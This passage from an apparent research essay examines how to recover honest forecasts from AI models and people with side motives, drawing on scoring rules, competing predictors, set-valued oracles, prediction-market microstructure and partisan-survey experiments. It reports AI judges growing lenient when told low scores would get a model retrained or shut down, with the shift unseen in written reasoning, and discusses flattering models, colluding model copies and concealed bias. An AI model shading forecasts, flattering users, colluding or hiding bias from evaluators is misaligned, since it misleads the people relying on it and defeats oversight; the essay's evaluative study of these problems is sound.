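When the decision does change the event, an evaluator can ask for a separate forecast for each way people might react. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) illustrate this with Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A government might impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. If an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, no single forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it. But a forecaster can accurately forecast a 0% chance with distancing and a 100% chance without it.

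Asking for a forecast under each possible reaction works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the reaction named in the question. The method is also safest when no hidden factor influences both the reaction and the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Asking for the risk at each interest rate could solve that problem, but customers may also change their finances to look safer to the model, and a forecast for each rate does not account for that. The question must also describe the reactions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each restaurant but doesn't specify a dish, so a prediction of disappointment could still steer the professor towards a cheap dish.

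Conditional forecasts also give forecasters an incentive to steer decisions toward options whose outcomes are easier to predict. In a medical version of an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, surgery has a 50% chance of success, a drug has a 25% chance, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor operates and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster gives surgery only a 20% chance, the doctor prescribes the drug and the expected loss falls to 0.19, because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. The evaluator can't test the false forecast because nobody has the surgery, so all the forecasts it can check are accurate even though patients get the less effective treatment.

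One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. The forecaster then has an incentive to help the doctor choose the better treatment, but no incentive to report the exact chance that it will succeed. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score for the forecast about the chosen treatment, scaled so that it can never outweigh the difference in expected benefit between two treatments. The evaluator must specify what counts as a good outcome, which Hudson notes is often difficult, and must know a minimum for the difference in expected benefit to scale the added score.

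Another approach is to remove the reward for predictability. Without the p(1 − p) term, the expected loss in the start-up example is (r − p)², which equals 0.04(r − 0.5)² and is lowest at r = 50%. Boeken and colleagues give a formula that estimates this quantity from repeated outcomes, with at least two for each reaction that occurs. Such repetition is feasible for loans or traffic but not for a single election. The medical forecaster would also have no reason to lie about surgery, but would have a reason to be honest about it only if doctors sometimes operate.

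Chen and colleagues proposed choosing every option with some known probability and giving more weight to the scores of rarely chosen options, so that forecasters get the best expected score by being honest about every option. Hudson objects that people cannot credibly commit to taking terrible actions at random, and that very small probabilities would require very large amounts of training data.

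### Two predictors in competition

Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and scoring each by subtracting the others' average score from its own. With two predictors, the resulting scores add up to zero. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, both predictors benefit equally, so the benefit cancels out.

In the medical example, let the doctor use the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment. The possible lies then work out as follows:

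- If one predictor gives surgery 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the doctor still operates. The dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.09, and its rival's is +0.09.
- If one predictor gives the drug 60% instead of 25%, the doctor prescribes the drug, and the dishonest predictor loses about 0.12 to its rival.
- If both give surgery 20%, the doctor prescribes the drug and both score zero. But either could gain 0.09 by switching to 50%, so the arrangement is unstable.

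Hudson proves that when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the doctor chooses the better treatment and all the forecasts for that treatment are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. If both predictors wanted the doctor to prescribe the drug, and valued that at more than 0.09, both could understate how well surgery would work and neither would gain by being honest. Two copies of one language model could easily share such a preference, so competition between them protects less against a motive acquired in training than against the incentive to make events predictable.

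Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training reward the networks for influencing the decision maker's choice. Networks trained with ordinary scores became the most accurate about the actions that the decision maker took, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. In one version, the two predictions came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so they sometimes disagreed. This version provides some evidence that the method tolerates imperfect knowledge. The experiments did not include language models.

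### Ranges instead of single numbers

Even an honest forecaster may have several accurate forecasts to choose from. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, how likely a start-up is to succeed. The forecast would prove accurate whether the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, because the announcement affects the chance of success. By choosing one, the oracle partly decides the company's future. Some researchers would instead ask how likely success would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder will read it, so the answer would describe a situation that won't occur.

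Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. It must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if the reader narrowed the set in any way and acted on the narrower set. If the answer has to be an interval, in many cases the oracle can find it by starting with the chance of success if it declines to answer, then repeatedly working out what the chance would become if it announced the previous figure. In Heitzig's example, the chance starts at 40%. Announcing 40% would make it 31%, announcing 31% would make it 23%, and the sequence settles at 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%".

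The recipe requires that a higher announcement never lowers the chance of success, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside those that its individual values would produce. Heitzig's full example breaks the second condition, because a wide range unsettles the founder. Without the restriction to intervals, the rule gives everything from 10% to about 26% and some isolated higher values. Neither answer includes 80% or 90%. A variant that includes all self-fulfilling values treats them equally, but it gives 10% to 90%, which helps the founder little.

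The rule can also give a range when only one number is accurate. In the earlier example, where 50% is the only accurate report, it would give "30% to 50%" for a start-up that would have a 30% chance without a forecast.

A fixed rule takes away the oracle's choice of announcement, but the rule still needs estimates of what would happen after announcements the oracle never makes. Only the estimate for the announcement it does make can be checked against an outcome. Heitzig suggests training one network only for accuracy to produce the estimates and using a separate program to pick the announcement. Without that separation, a model with a side motive could shift the range by biasing its estimates.

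### Evidence from current models

Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether a model's answer changes when the model is told how the answer will be used. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's "business sentiment" for a given month from −1 to 1. They used two versions of the prompt, which were identical except that one included a sentence disclosing that a regression would later use the score to predict that month's stock returns.

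The data ran from January 2022 to December 2024, and the model's knowledge cutoff was October 1, 2023. For each version, Cao and colleagues calculated the return from buying the 20% of companies with the highest scores and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

| Average monthly return | Before the knowledge cutoff | After the knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use disclosed | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Use not disclosed | 1.069% | 2.239% |
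| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

Only the difference before the cutoff was statistically significant at the 5% level. In a regression, the change in a company's score due to the extra sentence helped predict returns before the cutoff (coefficient 0.682, standard error 0.299) but not afterwards (coefficient 0.000, standard error 0.138). In a similar test, the model rated how much competition companies faced, with or without a sentence disclosing that the rating would help predict earnings. The disclosure made the ratings more predictive before the cutoff, but not afterwards.

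The most likely explanation is a combination of task-following and knowledge of past outcomes. "Business sentiment" is vague, and an assistant told that the score will be used to predict returns could reasonably give more weight to whatever relates to returns. If this had only improved how the model read the transcripts, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. It disappeared, which suggests that the sentence led the model to draw on what its training data contained about later prices. Cao and colleagues favour a similar explanation and stress that it requires no intent.

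That inference is uncertain because the data cover only 21 months before the cutoff and 15 after it, and the change in the regression coefficient was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). Removing company names and dates from the transcripts would be a useful check, because it would make past prices harder to recall without changing the disclosed purpose.

The experiment is weak evidence of a side motive. The added sentence did not mention approval, a penalty or anyone who would gain from a high score, and it did not suggest that the score would affect a decision or the returns themselves. It also changed what a good answer would be, and the model was rating sentiment rather than stating a probability.

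*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying only the consequence. Three AI judges labeled 1,520 fixed responses from other models as safe or unsafe. One prompt described no consequences. The others each added a sentence saying that low scores would cause the judged model to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently shut down, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users. The consequence doesn't affect whether a response is safe, so an unbiased judge should ignore it.

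The judges usually became more lenient. The largest shift came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. The share it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. Of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, type of response and consequence, 58 showed more leniency or no change. That count overstates the consistency because it includes cases such as a set of refusals that one judge did not label unsafe under any prompt.

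The pattern doesn't clearly match a motive. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of shutdown to have a larger effect than retraining, but it had a smaller effect for all three judges on the subtly harmful responses in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. They also expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter, but it generally made them more lenient. Leniency in all three conditions could reflect a tendency to favour the judged model or a general reaction to any additional sentence about the evaluation. Testing a prompt with an irrelevant extra sentence would have helped to separate these explanations. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments, so an evaluator who relied on that reasoning would have missed the shift.

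A single sentence in the instructions can greatly change a model's conclusions even if it doesn't mention the consequences of a forecast. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial AI agents the same financial data and varied what the instructions said about earlier research. The agent Opus found evidence of a real signal in 32% of samples when told that timing the market was very unlikely to work, 46% with neutral instructions, and 61% when told that earlier research indicated a real signal. The corresponding figures for the agent Terra were 34%, 68% and 87%. Some shift is reasonable because these statements were presented as evidence. A test of whether consequences affect a model's forecast therefore has to describe them without implying anything about the answer.

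Very few experiments vary the consequences of a probability forecast while holding everything else fixed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a "High Personal Stakes" prompt, in which the user says that getting the forecast right is extremely important. This makes accuracy more important but gives the model no reason to prefer one answer over another. There is still little evidence on how much current models shade their forecasts to influence decisions.

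Boutilier's ceremony example suggests a cleaner test. An evaluator could ask a model for the chance of rain and vary only who would benefit if the mayor moved the ceremony indoors. The venue cannot affect the weather, and the beneficiary's identity is not evidence about it, so the model's belief should stay the same. This would not work with a bank run, because telling the model that a newspaper will publish its forecast gives it a good reason to change its estimate.

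## How markets separate informed trades from other trades

Dealers in financial markets also need to distinguish trades based on knowledge from trades made for other reasons, but they can't rerun a trade and change only who benefits. When someone wants to buy, the dealer must quote a price without knowing whether the buyer has learned something about the asset, has cash to invest, wants to offset another risk, or hopes to push the price up. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out how much a dealer can infer from the trades alone. Their methods apply to AI models only by analogy, and parts of the analogy fail.

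### What one trade reveals

A market maker offers to buy and sell at posted prices. It loses money to traders who know more than it does and has to earn that money back from other traders. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1985. In their model, the gap between the market maker's buying and selling prices exists only to cover these losses, as Aldridge explains in *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026).

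Suppose a contract pays $1 if a start-up succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the market maker considers the two equally likely. A share m of traders know the outcome, and buy if the company will succeed or sell if it will fail. The rest buy or sell at random. If the company is going to succeed, the next order is a buy with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is going to fail, that probability is (1 − m)/2. The two add up to 1, so by Bayes' rule a buy moves the 50% estimate to

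(1 + m)/2

With m = 0.2, a buy raises the estimate to 60% and a sale lowers it to 40%. With m = 0.8, a buy raises it to 90% and a sale lowers it to 10%. The same order therefore moves the estimate further when a larger share of traders is informed.

These estimates are also the prices at which the market maker breaks even. With m = 0.2, it sells at 60 cents. Of every 100 buyers, 20 know that the company will succeed and cost the market maker 40 cents each, or $8 in total. The other 80 pay 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average, which gives the market maker an average profit of $8.

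Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, lets the informed trader choose how much to buy. One trader knows the asset's value, while "noise traders" place orders for unrelated reasons. The market maker sees only the total of all orders, y, and moves the price in proportion:

price = p₀ + λy

Here p₀ is the expected value before trading, and λ (Kyle's lambda) is the price impact of each share. In Aldridge's formulas, λ is the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise orders.

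Suppose the value averages $50 with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares. Then λ is $0.05 per share. If the true value is $60, the informed trader's best order is 100 shares. When the noise orders cancel out, that order raises the price to $55, and the trader makes $5 a share, or $500. An order of 200 shares would raise the price to $60 and leave no profit.

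If the noise orders were twice as large, λ would halve and the informed trader would buy 200 shares. The price would still rise to $55 on average, but the trader would make $1,000. In this model, the extra noise doesn't make the price less accurate, because the informed trader hides a larger order in it.

The probability of informed trading, or PIN, estimates the share of orders that come from informed traders. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains that the method treats each day's orders as a mixture of informed and uninformed ones and infers the proportions from the numbers of buys and sells. Suppose uninformed traders place about 50 buys and 50 sells every day. On 40% of days, private news leads informed traders to place another 50 orders, all on the same side. Those days then have about 100 orders on one side and 50 on the other. Someone with enough days of records could estimate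 these rates without identifying any informed trader. An average day has 20 informed orders out of 120, so the PIN is about 17%.

This works only if uninformed traders don't crowd onto one side too. Thousands of fans backing their own team would look like informed traders.

### Answers against a known motive

The uninformed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model are as likely to buy as to sell, but an AI trained to please its user favors the answer the user wants. Suppose a founder asks an AI whether a start-up will succeed and hopes for a "yes". The AI's belief is always correct, but it reports that belief only with probability 0.2 and otherwise says "yes".

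The model always says "yes" if the company will succeed, and says "yes" 80% of the time if it will fail. A "yes" therefore raises a 50% estimate of success only to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. A "no" means the company will fail, because the model never says "no" about a company that will succeed.

The next table keeps the share of candid answers at 0.2 and changes only what the model says the rest of the time.

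| Answer when the model does not give its belief | Chance of success after "yes" | Chance of success after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 56% | 0% |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | 60% | 40% |
| Always "no" | 100% | 44% |

The middle row is the Glosten–Milgrom market with m = 0.2. In the other two rows, an answer that goes against the motive is far more informative than one that goes with it. The founder can use this difference only by knowing which answer the motive favours. A model trained to sound sceptical would belong in the last row, and a founder who assumed it belonged in the first would take its routine "no" as proof of failure.

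Few models have fully accurate beliefs about a start-up. If the model's beliefs were right only 80% of the time, a "yes" would raise the estimate to 53% and a "no" would lower it to 20%. A "no" from a completely candid model with equally accurate beliefs would also lower it to 20%. The model's lean toward "yes" doesn't make a "no" less informative, because the model only answers "no" when it is being candid, however rare that is.

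That last condition is fragile. If the model that knows the truth gave an automatic "yes" 75% of the time and an accidental "no" 5% of the time, perhaps because it misread the question, a "no" would leave a 17% chance of success instead of 0%. Answers against the motive are also uncommon. In the original example, the founder would hear "no" only one time in ten.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) found a bias of this kind in a study of 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. In markets about a single company or person, events happened less often than the price of a YES contract implied, at every price level. Traders were overpaying for YES, so buying NO went against the general tendency. In one market, on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, the YES price fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents as members of a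 college fraternity bought NO. Bezos did not attend, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that his stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event.

Bartlett and O'Hara also found that market makers lost money on one-sided trading mainly in markets that settled NO. That fits the illustration, but the result is borderline significant (t = −1.99), and it concerns market makers' losses rather than how informative each purchase was.

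### What price records can identify

So far the observer has known the share of informed traders and how the others behave. In *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey (2026) ask when someone who sees only prices and trading volumes could work out whether the event will happen. In their model, each change in the log-odds of the price comes from one of several hidden types of trader. Informed traders tend to push the price towards the truth, and manipulative traders tend to push it away from the truth. Uninformed traders push it the same way whatever the truth is. By this definition, someone who always buys YES to make a candidate look popular is uninformed, and so is the part of an AI model that always outputs "yes".

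No amount of data identifies the outcome in any of these cases:

- Every active type behaves the same way whether or not the event will happen.
- Reversing both the outcome and the traders' behaviour produces the same prices. A rising price fits informed traders and a coming "yes", but it also fits perverse traders and a coming "no".
- Manipulators exactly cancel out the informed traders.

Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues assume that informed traders push the market towards the truth, which removes the ambiguity about reversed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly need an outside assumption to infer an agent's goal, because the agent's behaviour fits the opposite goal pursued backwards equally well.

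The model also gives a condition under which inference succeeds. There must regularly be periods when informed traders are active and manipulators are not. In the main example, manipulators act only when trading volume is high, so quieter periods provide evidence free of manipulation, even if busy periods are uninformative.

The evidence can still build up slowly. In simulations with base weights of 40% informed traders, 40% noise traders and 20% manipulators, each price change added only about 0.015 in log-odds. At that rate, 100 changes would move an estimate from 50% to roughly 82%. When Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues varied the informed share, inferences from 100 price changes became much less accurate once that share dropped below about 15%. The simulated data came from the same model that the analysis assumed, so inference is likely to be harder in real markets.

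### Finding out which way a trade went

All of these methods require knowing whether an impatient buyer or an impatient seller started each trade. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, but its public data feed reports changes to one side of the list of offers without showing who accepted an offer. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, compared trade directions inferred from this feed with the blockchain record and found that they agreed about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard method for shares achieves about 80%.

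Errors on this scale remove most of the information in a trade. In the Glosten–Milgrom example with m = 0.2, a trade correctly labelled as a buy raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. If only 59% of labels are right, a buy label raises it to less than 52%.

The errors can also reverse a conclusion. When Dubach replaced the inferred directions with the true ones, Kyle's λ changed sign in 60% of the markets compared in one week and 43% in another. A wrong sign would suggest that buying lowers the price. Only 25 to 30 markets had enough data for each comparison, so the percentages are rough.

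Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, tested a simpler method, the tick rule, on 202 million Polymarket trades. The rule labels a trade as a buy if the price last rose and a sale if it last fell. It was right 49.83% of the time, and it labeled slightly too many trades as buys at low prices and too few at high prices. Part of the reason is that Polymarket often has long runs of trades at one price, during which the last price change is out of date.

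Mistaking the direction of a model's motive would do similar damage. If a model believes the probability is 60% but says 80% to please a founder, the evaluator should subtract 0.98 from its log-odds. An evaluator who assumes the model is being cautious might add 0.98 instead. The corrected figure would then be 91%, which is further from the model's belief than its original answer.

### Signs of an informed trader

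In the hours before the American and Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bet that it would happen and made about $1.2 million. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched two years of Polymarket data for similar cases. They scored each combination of trader and market on five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
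- how large it was compared with the trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader made it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

The 210,718 combinations that Mitts and Ofir flagged won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits. Part of that success comes from how they selected the trades, because profitability was one of the signals they used.

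Signals that don't use the result look much weaker. Qin and Yang examined the first large trade in each market, counting a trade as large if it was at least $100 and among the largest tenth in that market. These trades were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than average. Win rates can understate knowledge because they ignore the price. Someone who buys at 10 cents and wins a fifth of the time doubles their money on average, but lowers the group's win rate.

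Nechepurenko tried to measure how much of a market's price movement came before the public news. If a price rose from 20% to 60% before the news and to 100% afterwards, half of the movement came early. In a pilot study of 725 markets, this measure did not distinguish markets on events from a comparison group, and it changed with the method used to date the news. Nechepurenko concluded that detecting informed trading also requires information about the accounts, such as their age, source of funds and how often they had traded before.

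The meaning of a signal also depends on whether anyone could have known the answer in advance. Bartlett and O'Hara used a measure called VPIN, which averages the imbalance between buying and selling over blocks of equal trading volume. A block with 700 contracts bought and 300 sold has an imbalance of 0.4. They used only prices between 30 and 70 cents, because trading becomes one-sided anyway once the result is nearly certain. In markets about one person or company, high imbalances predicted losses for market makers, and the direction of trading predicted the outcome. Neither relationship held in markets on broad questions, such as where the S&P 500 share index would close.

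Hedging is harder to rule out. An airline that would lose heavily from a war might buy YES contracts on a strike at 17 cents as insurance, even if it thinks the chance of a strike is only 12%. The purchase would be large, one-sided and, if the strike happened, very profitable. Mitts and Ofir accept that some of the trades they flagged may be hedges, since they cannot see a trader's other positions. Kadane and colleagues described the same problem for experts with a stake in an event, and it cannot be solved with trading records from one platform.

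Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, points out that the visible orders in thinly traded markets come mostly from people whose beliefs are far from the current price. People with moderate beliefs often place none. An evaluator who ignored every "I don't know" from a model would have a similarly distorted sample of the model's beliefs.

### Price moves that last and price moves that fade

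One way to separate informed trades from others is to watch what the price does afterwards. If a buyer only had cash to invest, the price should fall back once other traders realise that nothing has changed, but it should stay up if the buyer knew something. Economists therefore divide a trade's effect on the price into a temporary part and a permanent part, and attribute the permanent part to information.

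Studies of prediction markets disagree about the size of the information component, the part of a trade's effect on price that is permanent. Qin and Yang studied 6,223 Polymarket markets and estimated that about 45% of the effect was permanent in the median market. Bartlett and O'Hara found that the effect of informed trading on Kalshi was almost entirely permanent. Dubach found no detectable information component in the median market among Polymarket's 100 busiest. The studies used different statistical models, platforms and selections of markets, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

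A field experiment raises a more basic problem. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, where people mostly bet with the platform's own currency. They randomly chose a third of the markets in which to push the price up by 5 percentage points and a third in which to push it down by 5, and they left the rest alone. The trades contained no information, so in an efficient market their effects should have disappeared.

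| Time since the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the effect that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of a meaningless trade's effect on the price remained after two months, probably because other traders took the new price as evidence. A lasting price change therefore shows that other traders treated a trade as informative, but not that the person who made it knew something.

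These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the trades. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, and when the question also appeared on another forecasting site. Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a follow-up experiment with a currency that people could exchange for dollars. By contrast, Colin Camerer found in an earlier experiment at racetracks that the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes. He cancelled the bets shortly before the race, and racing bettors may agree more closely on what the odds should be.

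Real manipulators may care about the price itself, for example because newspapers quote it, which would be a side payoff in the terms used for AI reports. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates that about $22,000 of net buying or selling typically accompanies a five-point price move, in markets where an effect was detectable. Manipulation would cost less than that, because the trader could resell the contracts. Obscure markets are cheaper to move, but the press rarely quotes them.

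Ibrahim and Zaki also found 44,976 episodes in which a price moved at least five points during heavy one-sided trading. They do not call these manipulation, because the same pattern can come from news, from informed traders who act before the news, or from ordinary trading in a thin market.

Markets can correct for biased traders if enough other people have a reason to bet against them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a 2026 study of election betting, found that traders' political preferences did not bias Kalshi's 2024 election prices, though 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. On PredictIt in 2016, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, people's bets followed their party more closely than on Kalshi. That fits the theory that a cap stops profit-seeking traders from setting the price, but the two markets also differed in other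 ways.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews research finding that attempts to manipulate a market can improve its price by attracting informed traders, who profit from correcting it. The paper itself studies a bias that markets failed to correct, in which online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A founder would worry about a similar mistake from a flattering model. Correction depends on informed traders who are willing to trade, and some markets have too few of them.

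### What carries over to AI models

When a founder asks a single model a question, the model has no opponents who profit from correcting it and no money at risk. In many conversations, nobody later checks its answer against the outcome. Developers can add some of these incentives and checks, for instance by having models place bets or by scoring them against each other, but ordinary conversations don't include them.

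Running more copies of the model does not create a market. Suppose ten sources like the one in the illustration all say "yes", and each independently gives its belief with probability 0.2. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.25, so together the ten answers raise a 50% estimate to 90%. If the ten are copies that share the same belief and are either all candid or all flattering, their answers give no more information than one answer, and the estimate stays at 56%. Copies of a model were trained on the same data and rewards, so the correct estimate is probably closer to 56%. Traders also copy each other and react to the same news, but they at least start with different information and interests.

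PIN could be misleading if applied to a flattering model. It treats a surge of one-sided orders as a sign of information, on the assumption that other orders roughly balance. But a flattering model's answers are one-sided when they ignore the evidence. A model that said "yes" to 90 out of 100 founders would look well informed by this measure, even though it might just be agreeable.

Kyle's λ and the division into temporary and permanent effects both need a price that other people's trades can move. The nearest equivalent in a conversation would be to check whether a model's answer returns to its earlier level once the pressure stops. That test would have the weakness that Rasooly and Rozzi found on Manifold. The shifted answer remains in the conversation and the model may stay close to it, so an answer that lasts is not necessarily a belief. Kyle's account of how noise hides informed trades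 might still apply. A model that deliberately concealed a bias could bias its answers most on questions where they already vary a lot, and an evaluator who looked only for unusual answers would miss it.

The reasoning in Glosten and Milgrom's model applies best to AI forecasts, because it needs only Bayes' rule and an estimate of how often each answer would appear for each outcome. Past questions can supply that estimate. If an AI answered "no" for about 100 of 500 start-ups that failed, and never for one that succeeded, a new "yes" should raise a 50% estimate of success to 56%. As with recalibration, the founder can use that figure without knowing whether flattery produced the record. The record would look the same if the AI could recognise only a fifth of failures and honestly expected the other start-ups to succeed.

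The identification conditions from the latent-type model also seem to apply. An evaluator has to know in which direction the motive biases answers, and candid answers have to be common enough to show up in the data. A set of questions on which the model has nothing to gain from either answer corresponds to a period without manipulators. The evaluator would still have to assume that the model's knowledge of those questions is a fair guide to its knowledge of the rest.

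## Recovering beliefs from changed stakes and past errors

A market dealer has to take traders' motives as given, but an evaluator questioning a model or a person can often change the reward for accuracy. If the report changes when only that reward changes, the size of the change gives a clue to the side motive. When evaluators can't change the reward, they may still be able to tell from past errors that the forecaster treated some mistakes as worse than others. Researchers have tried both methods on people, but both rest on assumptions that are harder to defend for language models.

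### Solving for the belief

Under the Brier score, the best report is r = p + k/(2w), where p is the belief, k the side payoff and w the weight on accuracy. Two reports at different weights are enough to find both p and k. Suppose a forecaster gives a start-up an 80% chance when w is 1 and a 70% chance when w is 2:

0.80 = p + k/2

0.70 = p + k/4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives k = 0.40, and therefore p = 0.60. For any two weights,

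p = (w₂r₂ − w₁r₁)/(w₂ − w₁)

so the evaluator only needs to know the ratio between the weights.

For any two reports, some values of p and k will fit, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. A third report at w = 4 can test the formula, because the forecaster should then say 0.60 + 0.40/8, or 65%. An answer of 70% would mean that at least one assumption had failed.

The calculation assumes that the side payoff rises linearly with the report, and that neither this payoff nor the belief changes with the stakes. It also assumes that the report is not stuck at 0% or 100% and that the forecaster responds to the stakes at all. A report of 80% at every weight gives p = 0.80 and k = 0, which is correct for a candid forecaster but may be wrong for one that ignores the stakes. This is a practical concern because Wang and colleagues found that describing penalties to models barely changed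 the models' stated confidence.

The formula also magnifies small errors in the reports. If the second report had been 72% instead of 70%, the estimated belief would have risen from 60% to 64%. Stakes that are further apart reduce this effect. With weights of 1 and 4, the same two-point error in the second report would move the estimate by 2.7 points.

### Paying people for correct answers

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may enjoy giving the answer that flatters their party. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) modelled this "cheerleading" and tested the model by paying for correct answers.

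In the model, a respondent chooses between two answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Cheering is worth c, a correct answer earns a payment of I, and p is the chance, in the respondent's own view, that the flattering answer is correct. The respondent gives the flattering answer if

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

The term 1 + I has the same role as w in the Brier formula. Someone who gives the flattering answer a 30% chance of being correct will choose it without payment if c is at least 0.4. With a payment of I = 1, c has to be at least 0.8, so a respondent with c = 0.6 would cheer when unpaid and answer sincerely when paid. Someone who thinks the two answers are equally likely loses nothing by cheering, so the threshold is zero at every payment and paying for correct answers has no effect.

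Bullock and colleagues first surveyed 419 Democrats and Republicans in a national online experiment in October 2008. For about half of them, each correct answer earned another entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, worth roughly 17 cents an answer. The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 partisans recruited online. Some received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Others could also choose "don't know" and receive a fifth to a third of the payment for a correct answer.

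| Gap between the parties' average answers, as a share of the scale | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| Payment for correct answers | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Payment for correct answers and "don't know" | not tested | 2.8% |

When "don't know" earned money, respondents chose it 48% of the time, even though a correct answer paid at least three times as much. This is good evidence that many of them knew they were guessing. The gap between the parties also fell further, from 5.8% to 2.8%, but this is less informative because Bullock and colleagues placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties. Moving a random 48% of the answers to that point would have cut the gap to about 3.0%, so people who still gave an answer seem to have been about as divided as before.

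The size of the payment varied, so the experiment also allowed a rough version of the three-report test. The gap was 56% smaller than in the unpaid group when a correct answer paid 10 cents, and 80% smaller when it paid $1. The larger payment reduced the gap more, as expected, but the difference between the two was only marginally significant, and 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did.

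Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found a similar effect in nationally representative surveys from 2004 and 2008. They asked for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced the bias from 11.5 to 6.1 points. Later experiments with such payments have generally found smaller reductions, of about a third on average.

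In the 2008 survey, another group received no payment, only a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the research. The bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. The message is free and reduced the bias about as much as payment did, which is useful for survey researchers. But it makes solving for beliefs harder, because if a message can have about the same effect as $2, the size of the payment is a poor measure of how much w has changed.

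Payment may also change the belief itself. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is president. With money at stake, the same person might search their memory longer or use a less partisan rule. The unpaid answer would then have been a sincere but lazy inference.

In that case the formula gives the wrong result. Suppose k is 0.20, and extra thought lowers the forecaster's belief from 70% to 65% when w rises from 1 to 2. The reports would be 80% and 70%, as in the first example, and the evaluator would infer a belief of 60% that the forecaster never held. A language model told that accuracy matters more could also reason for longer and reach a different estimate. An evaluator could reduce this risk by letting the model finish its reasoning before telling it the stakes.

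Another result from the 2008 experiment complicates the idea that paid answers are closer to people's beliefs. A one-standard-deviation shift towards the Democratic answers was associated with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Barack Obama among unpaid respondents, compared with 13 points among paid respondents. If a belief is whatever best explains a person's answers and choices, the unpaid answers seem closer to people's beliefs. But a vote can express party loyalty as well as a view of the economy, so cheerleading could explain both the answers and the voting intentions. Bets and other choices that pay only for accuracy would be a better check.

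### When the stakes themselves distort reports

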